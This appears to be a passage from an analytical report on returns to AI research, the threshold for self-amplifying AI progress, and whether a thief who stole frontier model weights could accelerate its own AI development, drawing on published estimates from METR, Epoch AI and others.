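The developer could avoid this by training models of the same capability with less and less compute instead of training more capable ones. Experiments on those models would also need less and less compute. But for as long as it did this, the developer would give up smarter models, and so would lose the doubling of r that Davidson and Houlden added in their first correction.

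By their figures, a developer that uses each doubling of training efficiency for smarter models gets two doublings of research labour and no extra experiments. If it keeps the frontier where it is, it gets at most one doubling of both labour and experiments. With α at 0.5 these are worth the same, so r is 1.2 either way, as long as the compute needed to run models falls at the same rate as the compute needed to train them. Keeping the frontier fixed is more robust, because r then doesn't depend on σ. But it produces many copies of roughly the same AI researcher, and the developer would eventually need to move the frontier to get a better one.

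Better judgement could also reduce the need for experiments. The best human researchers seem to learn much more from each experiment than good ones do. Greenblatt suggests training AI systems to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, so that developers would run only those whose outcome is uncertain. Whitfill and Wu's estimates can't show whether speed or skill would replace compute where extra people do not, because their data don't distinguish between kinds of labour and companies can't hire staff who think 30 times as fast.

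Small experiments help in a similar way if their results carry over to large models. If researchers can learn what they need from a run a thousandth the size of a frontier run, they can do a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this does not change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. Those conditions would change only if AI researchers kept getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

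### Gains that appear only in large training runs

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides some evidence on whether small runs are a good guide. In it, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, who compared the Transformer with the older LSTM design, try to explain an estimate that pretraining became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues removed the modern features of a small Transformer one at a time, including its method of adjusting weights and the way it keeps track of word order, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7 times over the LSTM, but the measured total was only 7.9 times because the features overlapped. After adding other innovations from published work, they could explain a gain of less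 than 100-fold for small training runs.

They then trained models of different sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (weights). Removing the newer features made the models worse by about the same amount at every size, so small experiments would have been a good guide to the value of those features. But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of compute.

The other large-scale gain came from correcting a mistake. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models rather than more data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a result known as Chinchilla after the model they trained. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models in Kaplan's experiments. The error wasted little compute in small training runs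 but more in large ones, where developers were spending the most.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute typical of notable models by 2023, which was less than the largest runs used. Their reconstruction gives a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The switch to the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction for a factor of 3.7, which together make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Most of this total is extrapolated. It also conflicts with *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the earlier study behind the 22,000-fold estimate, which allowed for gains that grow with scale in some of its statistical models and found the effect negligible.

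If the newer result is right, even estimates of the speed of progress depend on the baseline model. Much of the progress measured against the LSTM disappears when the baseline is an early Transformer.

Cunningham and colleagues use a simple equation to show how fixed compute could limit the gains from better algorithms. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so better algorithms always help. In their extreme alternative, capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect until the developer gets more compute. Under this alternative, a thief with AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips could improve capability only until A reached T.

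This also affects the fourth correction. Gundlach and colleagues' yearly rates are 1.5 times for small runs and 2.5 times for the largest, which implies that progress at a fixed scale is only 44% as fast as progress at a growing one. Davidson and Houlden used 56%, which they took from image recognition. Using 44% lowers their final estimate from 1.2 to 0.94. Using Ho's figure of 2.23 times for the largest runs gives 1.08.

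Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the same finding. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because developers kept building larger computers. They had little reason to look for designs that waste less compute at small scale, and they could not have tested designs that needed more compute than anyone owned. If compute stopped growing, or if a developer told its AI researchers to improve themselves using a fixed number of chips, research might shift towards methods that make better use of small runs, which university researchers already pursue to some extent.

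They mention a measurement that fits this explanation, though they don't use it as evidence. Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, as fast as Gundlach and colleagues' rate for the largest runs, even though the runs used to match GPT-2 were getting smaller. GPT-2's level is a single, low target, and methods that reach it quickly may not produce better AI researchers. But if research on fixed compute could keep up that pace more generally, the correction for hardware scale would be unnecessary, and Davidson and Houlden's other steps would give an r of about 2.1.

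## Are today's AI systems past the threshold?

The estimates for full automation don't show whether AI research is already speeding itself up, because no developer has reached that stage. For the stage where people still do part of the work, Cunningham and colleagues answer this question by multiplying three factors: the return to research, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of AI capability to software efficiency.

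The product is the strength of the feedback. If it is 0.5, a 10% improvement in software brings enough extra research for a further 5% improvement, which brings another 2.5%, and so on, for a total of 20%. If it is above one, each round is larger than the last, and progress speeds up even if the developer hires nobody and buys no chips. This can happen before AI does all the research.

### How strong is the feedback?

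Cunningham and colleagues put the first factor, the return to research, at about one. For the third factor, they compare the training compute of many models with the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They find that scores rise by about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute, and they assume that doubling software efficiency helps as much. That assumption may be wrong if better algorithms help mainly in the largest training runs.

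Nobody has measured the second factor, so Cunningham and colleagues work out how large it would need to be. The three factors multiply to more than one when the second is above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to it had made its research 15% more productive.

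They compare this requirement with recent experience. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write software with little supervision. Studies at the time did not show conclusively that AI made engineers faster, and one influential experiment found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

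The table shows the same calculation for other gains in research effort over those 16 points.

| Growth in research effort | Gain per index point | Strength of the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 |
| 12-fold | 16% | 1.0 |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from staff judging their own productivity, and technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI systems, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) had already criticised a similar staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It thought the results provided little evidence because of the sample size and the framing of the questions, and because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

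Also, when staff work faster, research effort rises less than proportionally. If labour and experiments matter equally, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, and the gain per point falls to about 4%.

A second method supports the same conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues show that the second factor equals the value of one index point, measured in extra copies of a model, multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. Older estimates put the value of a point between 0.15 and 0.3. At those values, a gain of 9% per point would require Anthropic to spend between 29% and 58% of its research budget on running AI researchers. Developers publish almost nothing about this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

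They also expect the second factor to rise. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the 9% average probably understates what the latest points are worth. In a comparison by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. METR had summarised the paper by 22 July 2026, so the calibration also leaves out newer models.

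The result is just as sensitive to the first factor, the return to research. If that return were 1.8 instead of 1, the fourfold figure would put Anthropic at the threshold. Ho's best guess for the speed of software progress implies a return of 2.1 if research effort triples each year, so the published evidence doesn't rule out a return of 1.8.

### How much of the research does AI do?

Developers have begun to publish their own measures of automation. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated closely with people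 in more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any of it.

To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation, so Claude was judging its own contribution. Even if the ratings are right, the index doesn't measure the second factor, because the share of tasks that AI leads doesn't show how much extra research results.

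In *Research acceleration*, a post from September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

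The parts of research that people still do can limit how much AI speeds up the whole. Suppose AI takes over 80% of the working time on a project and does that part ten times as fast. The project then finishes only 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would finish only five times as fast. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an example at Anthropic, where the time people needed to review code became the constraint as Claude wrote more of it.

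Results from outside tests are also mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si and colleagues in which experts rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with people's ideas. They also cite a 2026 paper by Trehan and Chopra, who had AI systems attempt four research projects and found weaknesses in both judgement and execution. In the developers' own tests, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but they solve few complex debugging problems.

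*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that tests of this kind may not reflect how much research AI automates in practice. It proposes that developers track other quantities, including the share of their research spending that goes on capital rather than labour. That figure would help fill the gap in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

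### Has the pace of progress doubled?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress within one year, if AI is plausibly the cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic did not believe its models had reached that threshold. Its later estimates of the speed-up rose quickly. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic estimated 1.5 times or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and then about 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5.

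METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most recent outside measurement. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier pace, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's full range as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9 times. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku report because it includes models that Anthropic has not released.

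The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls that figure very uncertain and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of four measures by April 2026 and attributed it to reasoning models. This suggests that a new kind of model can speed up progress without AI doing the research.

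Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the removals partly by arguing that an account of what drove the speed-up could help others go faster.

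Progress can double in pace even when feedback is below the threshold. Suppose staff, chips and training runs keep growing at their usual rates, and the feedback has a constant strength p. Each improvement leads to another that is p times as large, so the total effect is 1 + p + p² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − p). With p at 0.5, progress settles at twice its former pace, but it stays that fast only while the other inputs keep growing.

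| Speed-up at Anthropic | Feedback strength that would produce it |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times (bottom of METR's range) | 0.23 |
| 1.4 times (with other companies' models) | 0.29 |
| 1.9 times (Anthropic's index) | 0.47 |
| 3 times (top of METR's range) | 0.67 |

These values are below one because the formula assumes a steady pace, which always gives a value below one. A company just past the threshold might also be moving twice as fast as before, and still be accelerating. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* likewise argues that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplifying research, and that companies just below and just past the threshold look alike. A pace that keeps rising while staff and chips grow at their old rates would distinguish a company past the threshold from one below it.

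METR's central estimate suggests stronger feedback than a sceptical reading of the staff surveys does. If AI had only doubled research effort over the 16 points, the feedback strength would be 0.28 and the pace would have risen only about 1.4-fold. Either the feedback is stronger than 0.28 or something other than AI caused part of the speed-up.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reaches a more alarming conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She argues that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold, although the company's listing papers said only that it "may imminently meet" it. She reasons that doubling the overall pace of progress requires software to improve two to three times as fast, because training compute grows no faster than before. If labour and experiments matter equally, AI must be speeding up researchers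 by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

This agrees with informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported working about 12 times as fast with its best internal model. Infobae reports that METR considered those answers very weak evidence. Cotra expects the gains to compound, but her estimate alone doesn't put Anthropic past the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' model. On her assumption about experiments, a tenfold speed-up of researchers raises research effort only 3.2-fold, which would pass the threshold only if the speed-up had come from a gain of less than 7.5 points on the index. Opus 4.8 alone was 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The most recent gains could be above the threshold even if the average is below it.

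Many forecasters expected less. In August 2025 METR published *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study of forecasts about effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Experts gave a median chance of 20% that it would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave 8%. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. In May 2026 Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. That would be close to full automation, a more demanding condition than a tripled growth rate.

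### A burst on tasks that are easy to check

The acceleration may not spread to everything that AI does. METR's estimate comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration on such tasks is more likely in the near term than a general one. AI can try thousands of ways to make a program faster and keep the fastest, but it can't test new model designs as easily because each test may need an expensive training run.

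They describe two ways in which this could produce a short burst. In the first, AI improves only part of the process. Suppose two stages of training each use half of the compute, and AI makes one stage ten times as efficient. Total compute falls to 55% of its original level, so overall efficiency rises about 1.8-fold. Even if that stage needed no compute, overall efficiency would only double. The feedback might start above the threshold, then fade as the other stage came to use nearly all the compute.

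In the second, the part that AI improves has a low ceiling. If the code that runs a model on a chip already achieves 50% of the chip's capacity, research can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a model of AI research as apple-picking, in which AI working by itself quickly gathers the easy gains and then makes little further progress.

A burst could also improve some abilities without improving others. AI might become much better at mathematics and programming, which are close to the work of improving algorithms, but no better at judgement or at learning quickly in unfamiliar settings. The software would then improve rapidly with little effect on the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues allow that narrow progress could spread, for instance if such a system found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

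A narrow burst could be valuable to a thief even if it ended soon, because success at some of the tasks the thief might want done, such as breaking into computer networks, is usually easy to check.

### What this means for a model stolen now

If the feedback is below the threshold, a stolen model raises the thief's software efficiency and speeds up its research, but the extra speed doesn't keep increasing by itself. Suppose the theft multiplies the thief's software efficiency by eight, the thief would otherwise use its own model in the same way, and there is no crowding. With a return to research of 1 and a feedback strength of 0.56, the advantage falls to 2.9-fold by the time the thief would have reached eight times its starting efficiency without the theft, and to 1.6-fold by the time it would have reached 64 times.

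A thief with no useful AI assistants of its own would gain more, until it would have had comparable ones anyway. It would still need good researchers and would have to keep adding staff and chips to maintain the pace. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of model training entirely by itself.

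The same weights could pass the threshold later, because the second factor depends on how the thief uses the model as well as on the model itself. For example, the thief could spend more on running it. The table multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by the value of an index point and by 6.5, with the return to research set to 1.

| Share of research spending | Feedback strength if a point is worth 0.15 | If a point is worth 0.3 |
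|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| 60% | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| 100% | 0.98 | 1.95 |

At the higher value, a thief that raised the share from 10% to 60% would go from far below the threshold to just above it without changing the weights. The share is a good guide only if the thief spends sensibly. Running thousands of copies that wait for experiments or human reviewers would not help. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of its research compute used for internal coding shows how quickly a developer can change this part of its spending.

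Better tools are the other way to cross the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* distinguishes the gain a model could bring to research from the fraction that survives testing, reviewing and building the next model. Progress amplifies itself if the surviving gain outweighs the growing difficulty of research. Suppose the potential gain is 1.5 times what is needed. If half of it survives, the surviving gain is 0.75 times what is needed, which is below the threshold of 1. If the thief builds automatic tests that catch errors people used to look for, and 80% survives, it is 1.2 times what is needed, which is above the threshold.

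An AI research process can pass the threshold with people still involved, as long as they evaluate and use the AI's work efficiently. Even an almost fully autonomous system can fall short if most of its results are wrong or are never used in the next model.

Delay can also hurt the thief, because improvements become harder to find as its software gets better. If the thief takes too long to build the tools, the same feedback may no longer be enough.

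## Could the thief's returns differ from the leader's?

Published estimates of r describe whole fields of research or leading companies. Cunningham and colleagues use a single return to research of about one, taken from the growth of leading developers. Whitfill and Wu include the Chinese company DeepSeek in their data, but their method gives all four companies the same σ and lets them differ only in general productivity. Neither paper estimates r for a follower or a thief. Most arguments about a thief's r therefore rely on the models, with some support from measurements of progress by developers behind the leaders.

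In Davidson and Houlden's version, r is λα/β, and their median values give r = 1.2. The table shows what each parameter depends on and how far it would have to change, with the other two held fixed, to bring r down to the threshold.

| Part of r | What it mainly depends on | Median value | Value that makes r equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty exponent, β | How quickly good ideas run out | 0.25 | 0.30 |
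| Crowding exponent, λ | How the developer organises its research | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Labour share, α | The balance between researchers and experiments | 0.5 | 0.42 |

The difficulty exponent depends mostly on the technology. A thief working on the same kind of software as the leader, at the same level of efficiency and on a similar scale, should find that ideas run out about as quickly. The other two parameters depend more on who is doing the research. A difference of a fifth or less in any of the three would be enough to put the thief and the leader on opposite sides of the threshold, and existing estimates are far too rough to detect a difference that small.

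Many disadvantages would slow a thief without changing r. For example, if the thief's research is half as productive as the leader's at every stage, only the constant θ changes.

### Chips and experiments

The most likely difference is that the thief has fewer chips than the leader. If the exponents are constant, this affects only the pace of the thief's progress.

The result changes if σ is below one, so that labour is a poor substitute for experiments, and if useful experiments must be about as large as a leading training run. Suppose σ is 0.5 and researchers and experiments have equal weight. In the formula that Whitfill and Wu use for research input, the labour share is then

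α = (1/L) ÷ (1/L + 1/K)

where L is the amount of research labour and K is the number of experiments. If the leader has one unit of each, its labour share is 0.5 and its r is 2.4 × 0.5 = 1.2. Now suppose a thief has as many researchers as the leader but can run only a fifth as many experiments. Its labour share is 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or about 0.17, and its r is 0.4. Most of its researchers are waiting for experiments, so 1% more of them adds only 0.17% to research input.

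With this shortage of experiments, an eightfold advantage from the theft would shrink rather than grow, falling to between 3.9-fold and 4.9-fold by the time the thief would have reached eight times its starting efficiency without the theft. The exact figure depends on how quickly the labour share keeps falling.

The example depends on the thief having fewer experiments per researcher than the leader, which doesn't follow from having fewer chips. A thief with a fifth of the leader's chips can run a fifth as many experiments and a fifth as many AI researchers. The ratio of experiments to researchers is the same, so r is still 1.2.

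The balance could shift against the thief in at least two ways. It might have a large human staff but few chips, and its chips might be scattered. Ord points out that training benefits greatly from having the chips in one data centre, while developers can spread the work of running a finished model across many places. A state that had collected chips in small batches could use them to run AI researchers but might struggle to carry out large experiments.

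The balance could also shift the other way. If the thief trains models a fifth the size of the leader's, its experiments can also be a fifth the size, so it can run as many as the leader. But it has only a fifth as many AI researchers. Labour is then the scarcer input, so its share rises to 0.83 and r rises to 2.

The next table gives the thief's r for different balances and values of σ, assuming the leader has an r of 1.2 and a labour share of 0.5.

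| Thief's experiments per researcher, compared with the leader's | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times as many | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| The same | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Half | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| A fifth | 0.4 | 0.96 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| A sixteenth | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

If σ is above one, a shortage of experiments raises r, because research output then depends more on labour, the input that grows as software improves. Whitfill and Wu's two main estimates of σ are about zero and 2.58, a range that covers every column, so even the direction of this effect is uncertain.

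A low σ would also hurt the leader. With σ at 0.5, the leader's r drops below one once its ratio of researchers to experiments reaches 1.4 times the starting level, and full automation would far exceed that. The thief's r could be below one while the leader's was still above it, but only for a short time. Once both were below one, the thief's advantage would fade for the same reason that the leader's progress slowed.

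### Algorithms that need large training runs

Some algorithms help more in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that companies at the frontier have therefore gained far more from new algorithms than small developers have. They estimate that for training runs of 10^16 operations, better algorithms may have brought only about a 20-fold gain in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain expected from better hardware under Moore's law.

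If a thief progressed only 44% as fast as the leader for the same research effort, as Gundlach and colleagues' yearly rates for small and large training runs imply, its r would fall from 1.2 to about 0.5. But those runs differ in size by a factor of millions, and a thief with a sixteenth of the leader's compute is much closer to the frontier than the small runs are.

We can estimate the thief's loss from another of their figures. Measured against the older LSTM design, the efficiency of modern Transformers appears to grow about 63% a year as training runs grow 4.1-fold a year. This implies that a developer with a sixteenth of the compute gets about 2.6 times less benefit from the newer design. That loss is large, but it doesn't grow unless the leader's training runs keep growing faster than the thief's.

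r itself would be lower for the thief if most of the ideas still to be found worked only in training runs larger than it could afford. In Cunningham and colleagues' extreme case, where better algorithms stop helping once they outrun the available compute, a thief with a sixteenth of the leader's training compute would reach that point four doublings earlier. Its r would then be zero while the leader was still improving.

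A small developer may also fail to recognise these ideas. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an algorithm might bring little improvement in small tests, or even make results worse, and still be valuable at scale. University of Chicago researchers report in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest past advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate.

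A thief avoids some of this problem because the leader has already run the large experiments behind the stolen model. The structure of the weights shows much of the leader's design, so the thief doesn't have to test rival designs to learn which works at scale. But the weights contain no ideas that the leader hasn't found yet.

Small scale may also have advantages. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found that developers of smaller models tended to get more out of their compute, perhaps because repeated experiments are easier at that size. The pattern was not statistically significant. Overall, small scale probably lowers r only a little for a thief with a sixteenth of the leader's compute, but a good deal for one with a thousandth.

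### Training methods, data and staff

A thief that takes only the weights has the leader's model but must train the next one with its own methods. How much this matters depends on how much training methods differ between companies.

Mertens and colleagues studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with the compute used to train it, and allowed for general progress over time. They treated any remaining advantage shared by a company's models as its "secret sauce", which includes better data and the use of strong models as teachers as well as better algorithms.

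DeepSeek used compute about 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. But among models from the same company, one at the 90th percentile was about 40 times as efficient as one at the 10th, so a company's average is a poor measure of what its staff know how to do. The results also come mainly from one test, although a mathematics test gave similar results.

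Differences between companies' methods mattered less at the frontier, where compute accounted for 80% to 90% of the best models' performance. A thief that could afford a leading training run would therefore lose relatively little by not knowing the leader's methods. Mertens and colleagues found that a company's methods matter most for small, efficient models, which a thief with few chips would have to rely on.

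A constant gap in training efficiency lowers the thief's level without changing r, but it could delay the feedback that makes r matter. Suppose the thief's training methods are a quarter as efficient as the leader's, and its largest training run is a quarter the size of the leader's. The thief has to improve its methods 16-fold, or four doublings, before a model it trains from scratch can match the one it stole. Until then, better training methods don't give it better AI researchers.

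During that period the thief can still improve the tools around the stolen model, fine-tune it and make it run more efficiently. Davidson and Houlden's factor of 1.45 for gains after pretraining implies that these are a little under a third of total gains. If they were the thief's only gains, its r would be about 0.4 instead of 1.2 until it caught up. That probably understates the thief's r, because it could move its researchers to work that still produced gains, and could continue training the stolen model instead of starting again.

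The stolen model would also help the thief close the gap. It can write training code, and the thief can train smaller models on its answers. It can also help with data, which may be the largest thing the thief is missing. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Li and colleagues that claimed a tenfold gain in training efficiency from one carefully built dataset, although most of the older web datasets in the study were within a factor of three of each other. If the thief's data is no worse than those older datasets, three- to tenfold is a reasonable guess for the part of the gap due to data.

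Experienced staff are harder to replace. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People who had worked on the same problem put the cost of human labour at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and the returns to their work fell much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run on a single task, so it is weak evidence about AI research in general, but it suggests that a thief with AI researchers and few good human ones could quickly use up the easy gains, while a leader with both kept improving.

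This disadvantage should disappear at full automation, when AI systems no longer need expert direction. Until then, each gain in the model's ability adds less to the thief's research effort, so the disadvantage weakens the thief's feedback more than it changes λ or β.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a paper on whether smaller models can catch up with the frontier, mentions improvements that are specific to one company's combination of models, hardware and surrounding tools. A thief with different chips would benefit less from these, which would reduce its initial gain but leave r much the same.

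### Catching up costs less than leading

Ideas are easier to find once someone else has found them. Economists who study how technology spreads often assume that a follower improves faster the further behind it is, because it has more to copy. A follower's returns can therefore look very high until it nears the frontier.

Suppose a follower is four doublings of efficiency behind the leader, and its research input doubles every year. It would need 12 months for each doubling if it did its own research. Copying takes a quarter as much research, so each doubling takes three months and the follower closes the gap in a year. Dividing the growth of its efficiency by the growth of its research input gives an r of 4 for that year. Once it has nothing left to copy, it goes back to one doubling a year, and its r falls to 1.

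MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast copying may be. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The paper measures how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls after a developer first reaches that level. Using the scores of models from 2023 to 2025 on an index of ten tests, it finds that the compute needed falls 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how it combines results for different levels. Its overall estimate for the following year is a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

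The next table converts those figures into the r a follower would appear to have if its research input tripled each year. The first row gives the usual estimate for pretraining for comparison.

| Fall in the compute needed, per year | Apparent r |
|---|---|
| 3-fold (pretraining, 2012 to 2023) | 1.0 |
| 2-fold (bottom of MIRI's interval) | 0.6 |
| 16-fold (MIRI's median result) | 2.5 |
| 20-fold (MIRI's expectation) | 2.7 |
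| 60-fold (MIRI's weighted average) | 3.7 |
| 200-fold (top of MIRI's interval) | 4.8 |

According to the post, catching up can be faster than leading because a strong model can write high-quality training data for smaller ones, and because one company's success shows its rivals that something is possible. The post also says that the pace of progress at the frontier is what matters for an intelligence explosion, so the apparent values in the table are not estimates of r under full automation.

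The rate is uncertain. Results for individual levels of ability ranged from a twofold to a 30,000-fold fall per year. In the discussion of the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that some starting points were models such as xAI's Grok 3, which used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Leaving out Grok 3 and one other model lowered the weighted average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. Later models may also have been trained more for the tests, and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. The critic still thought threefold was too low for catch-up progress, and predicted about a 13-fold fall for one level of ability over the following year.

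Mertens and colleagues found slower but still rapid progress. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years (roughly sevenfold a year), but the compute needed for the best models rose about 5,000-fold over the same period.

A theft uses up much of this easy progress on the first day. Suppose the same follower, four doublings behind, steals both the leader's model and its methods. It is then 16 times ahead of where it would have been without the theft. With nothing left to copy, it improves by one doubling over the next year. Without the theft, it would have gained four doublings that year by copying. Its advantage therefore falls from 16-fold to twofold, even though r for its own research is one. If the thief takes only the weights, it can still copy the leader's training methods, and the stolen model should make that easier.

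### How far behind are followers?

Developers of open-weight models are the closest thing to a follower that researchers can observe. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. At about 4.5 points per doubling of training compute, 8 points is equivalent to about 3.4 times as much compute. Epoch AI had earlier put the gap at three months and 7 points.

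Other measurements give a longer lag. *How far behind are open models?* measures, on 17 tests, how long it took an open model to match each score a closed model had reached. The lag was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide, although there are fewer of them and some are only partly private. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026.

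Given these lags, stealing a closed model on public sale would gain the thief roughly four to ten months of progress. Catching up by cheaper means would take about as long, if the lag stayed the same.

A constant lag means followers improve as fast as leaders. If followers' research input grows more slowly, they look more productive. Suppose both triple their software efficiency each year, while the leader's research input triples and the follower's only doubles. The leader's r is then 1 and the follower's is 1.6. The difference comes from copying and would disappear if the follower had to rely on its own ideas.

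*How far behind are open models?* finds that open models' lag has grown since January 2025, when it was shortest, and that the trend is much the same for Chinese open models alone. Leaders may have sped up or may be sharing less. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* argues that progress could slow substantially for developers behind the frontier if leading companies keep their methods and data to themselves, but predicts that those developers will keep catching up in the long run as long as some progress is shared. Such secrecy would make a theft more valuable.

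### Secrecy, safety and distrust

The thief's own behaviour could also change its returns, but there is much less evidence on this. The main estimates of crowding in software research come from an open chess project and published papers, so they show little about how a secret project would perform.

A thief that wants to hide the theft must limit how many people know about it. If it divides its research among four groups that never share results, and all four find the same ideas, it progresses only as fast as one group would, but r is unchanged. Returns fall if it adds more isolated groups as it grows, because each new researcher then mostly repeats what someone else has done. A fall in λ from 0.6 to 0.5 would bring r down to one. Secrecy should hinder the thief less after full automation, since AI researchers can share everything within one closed network.

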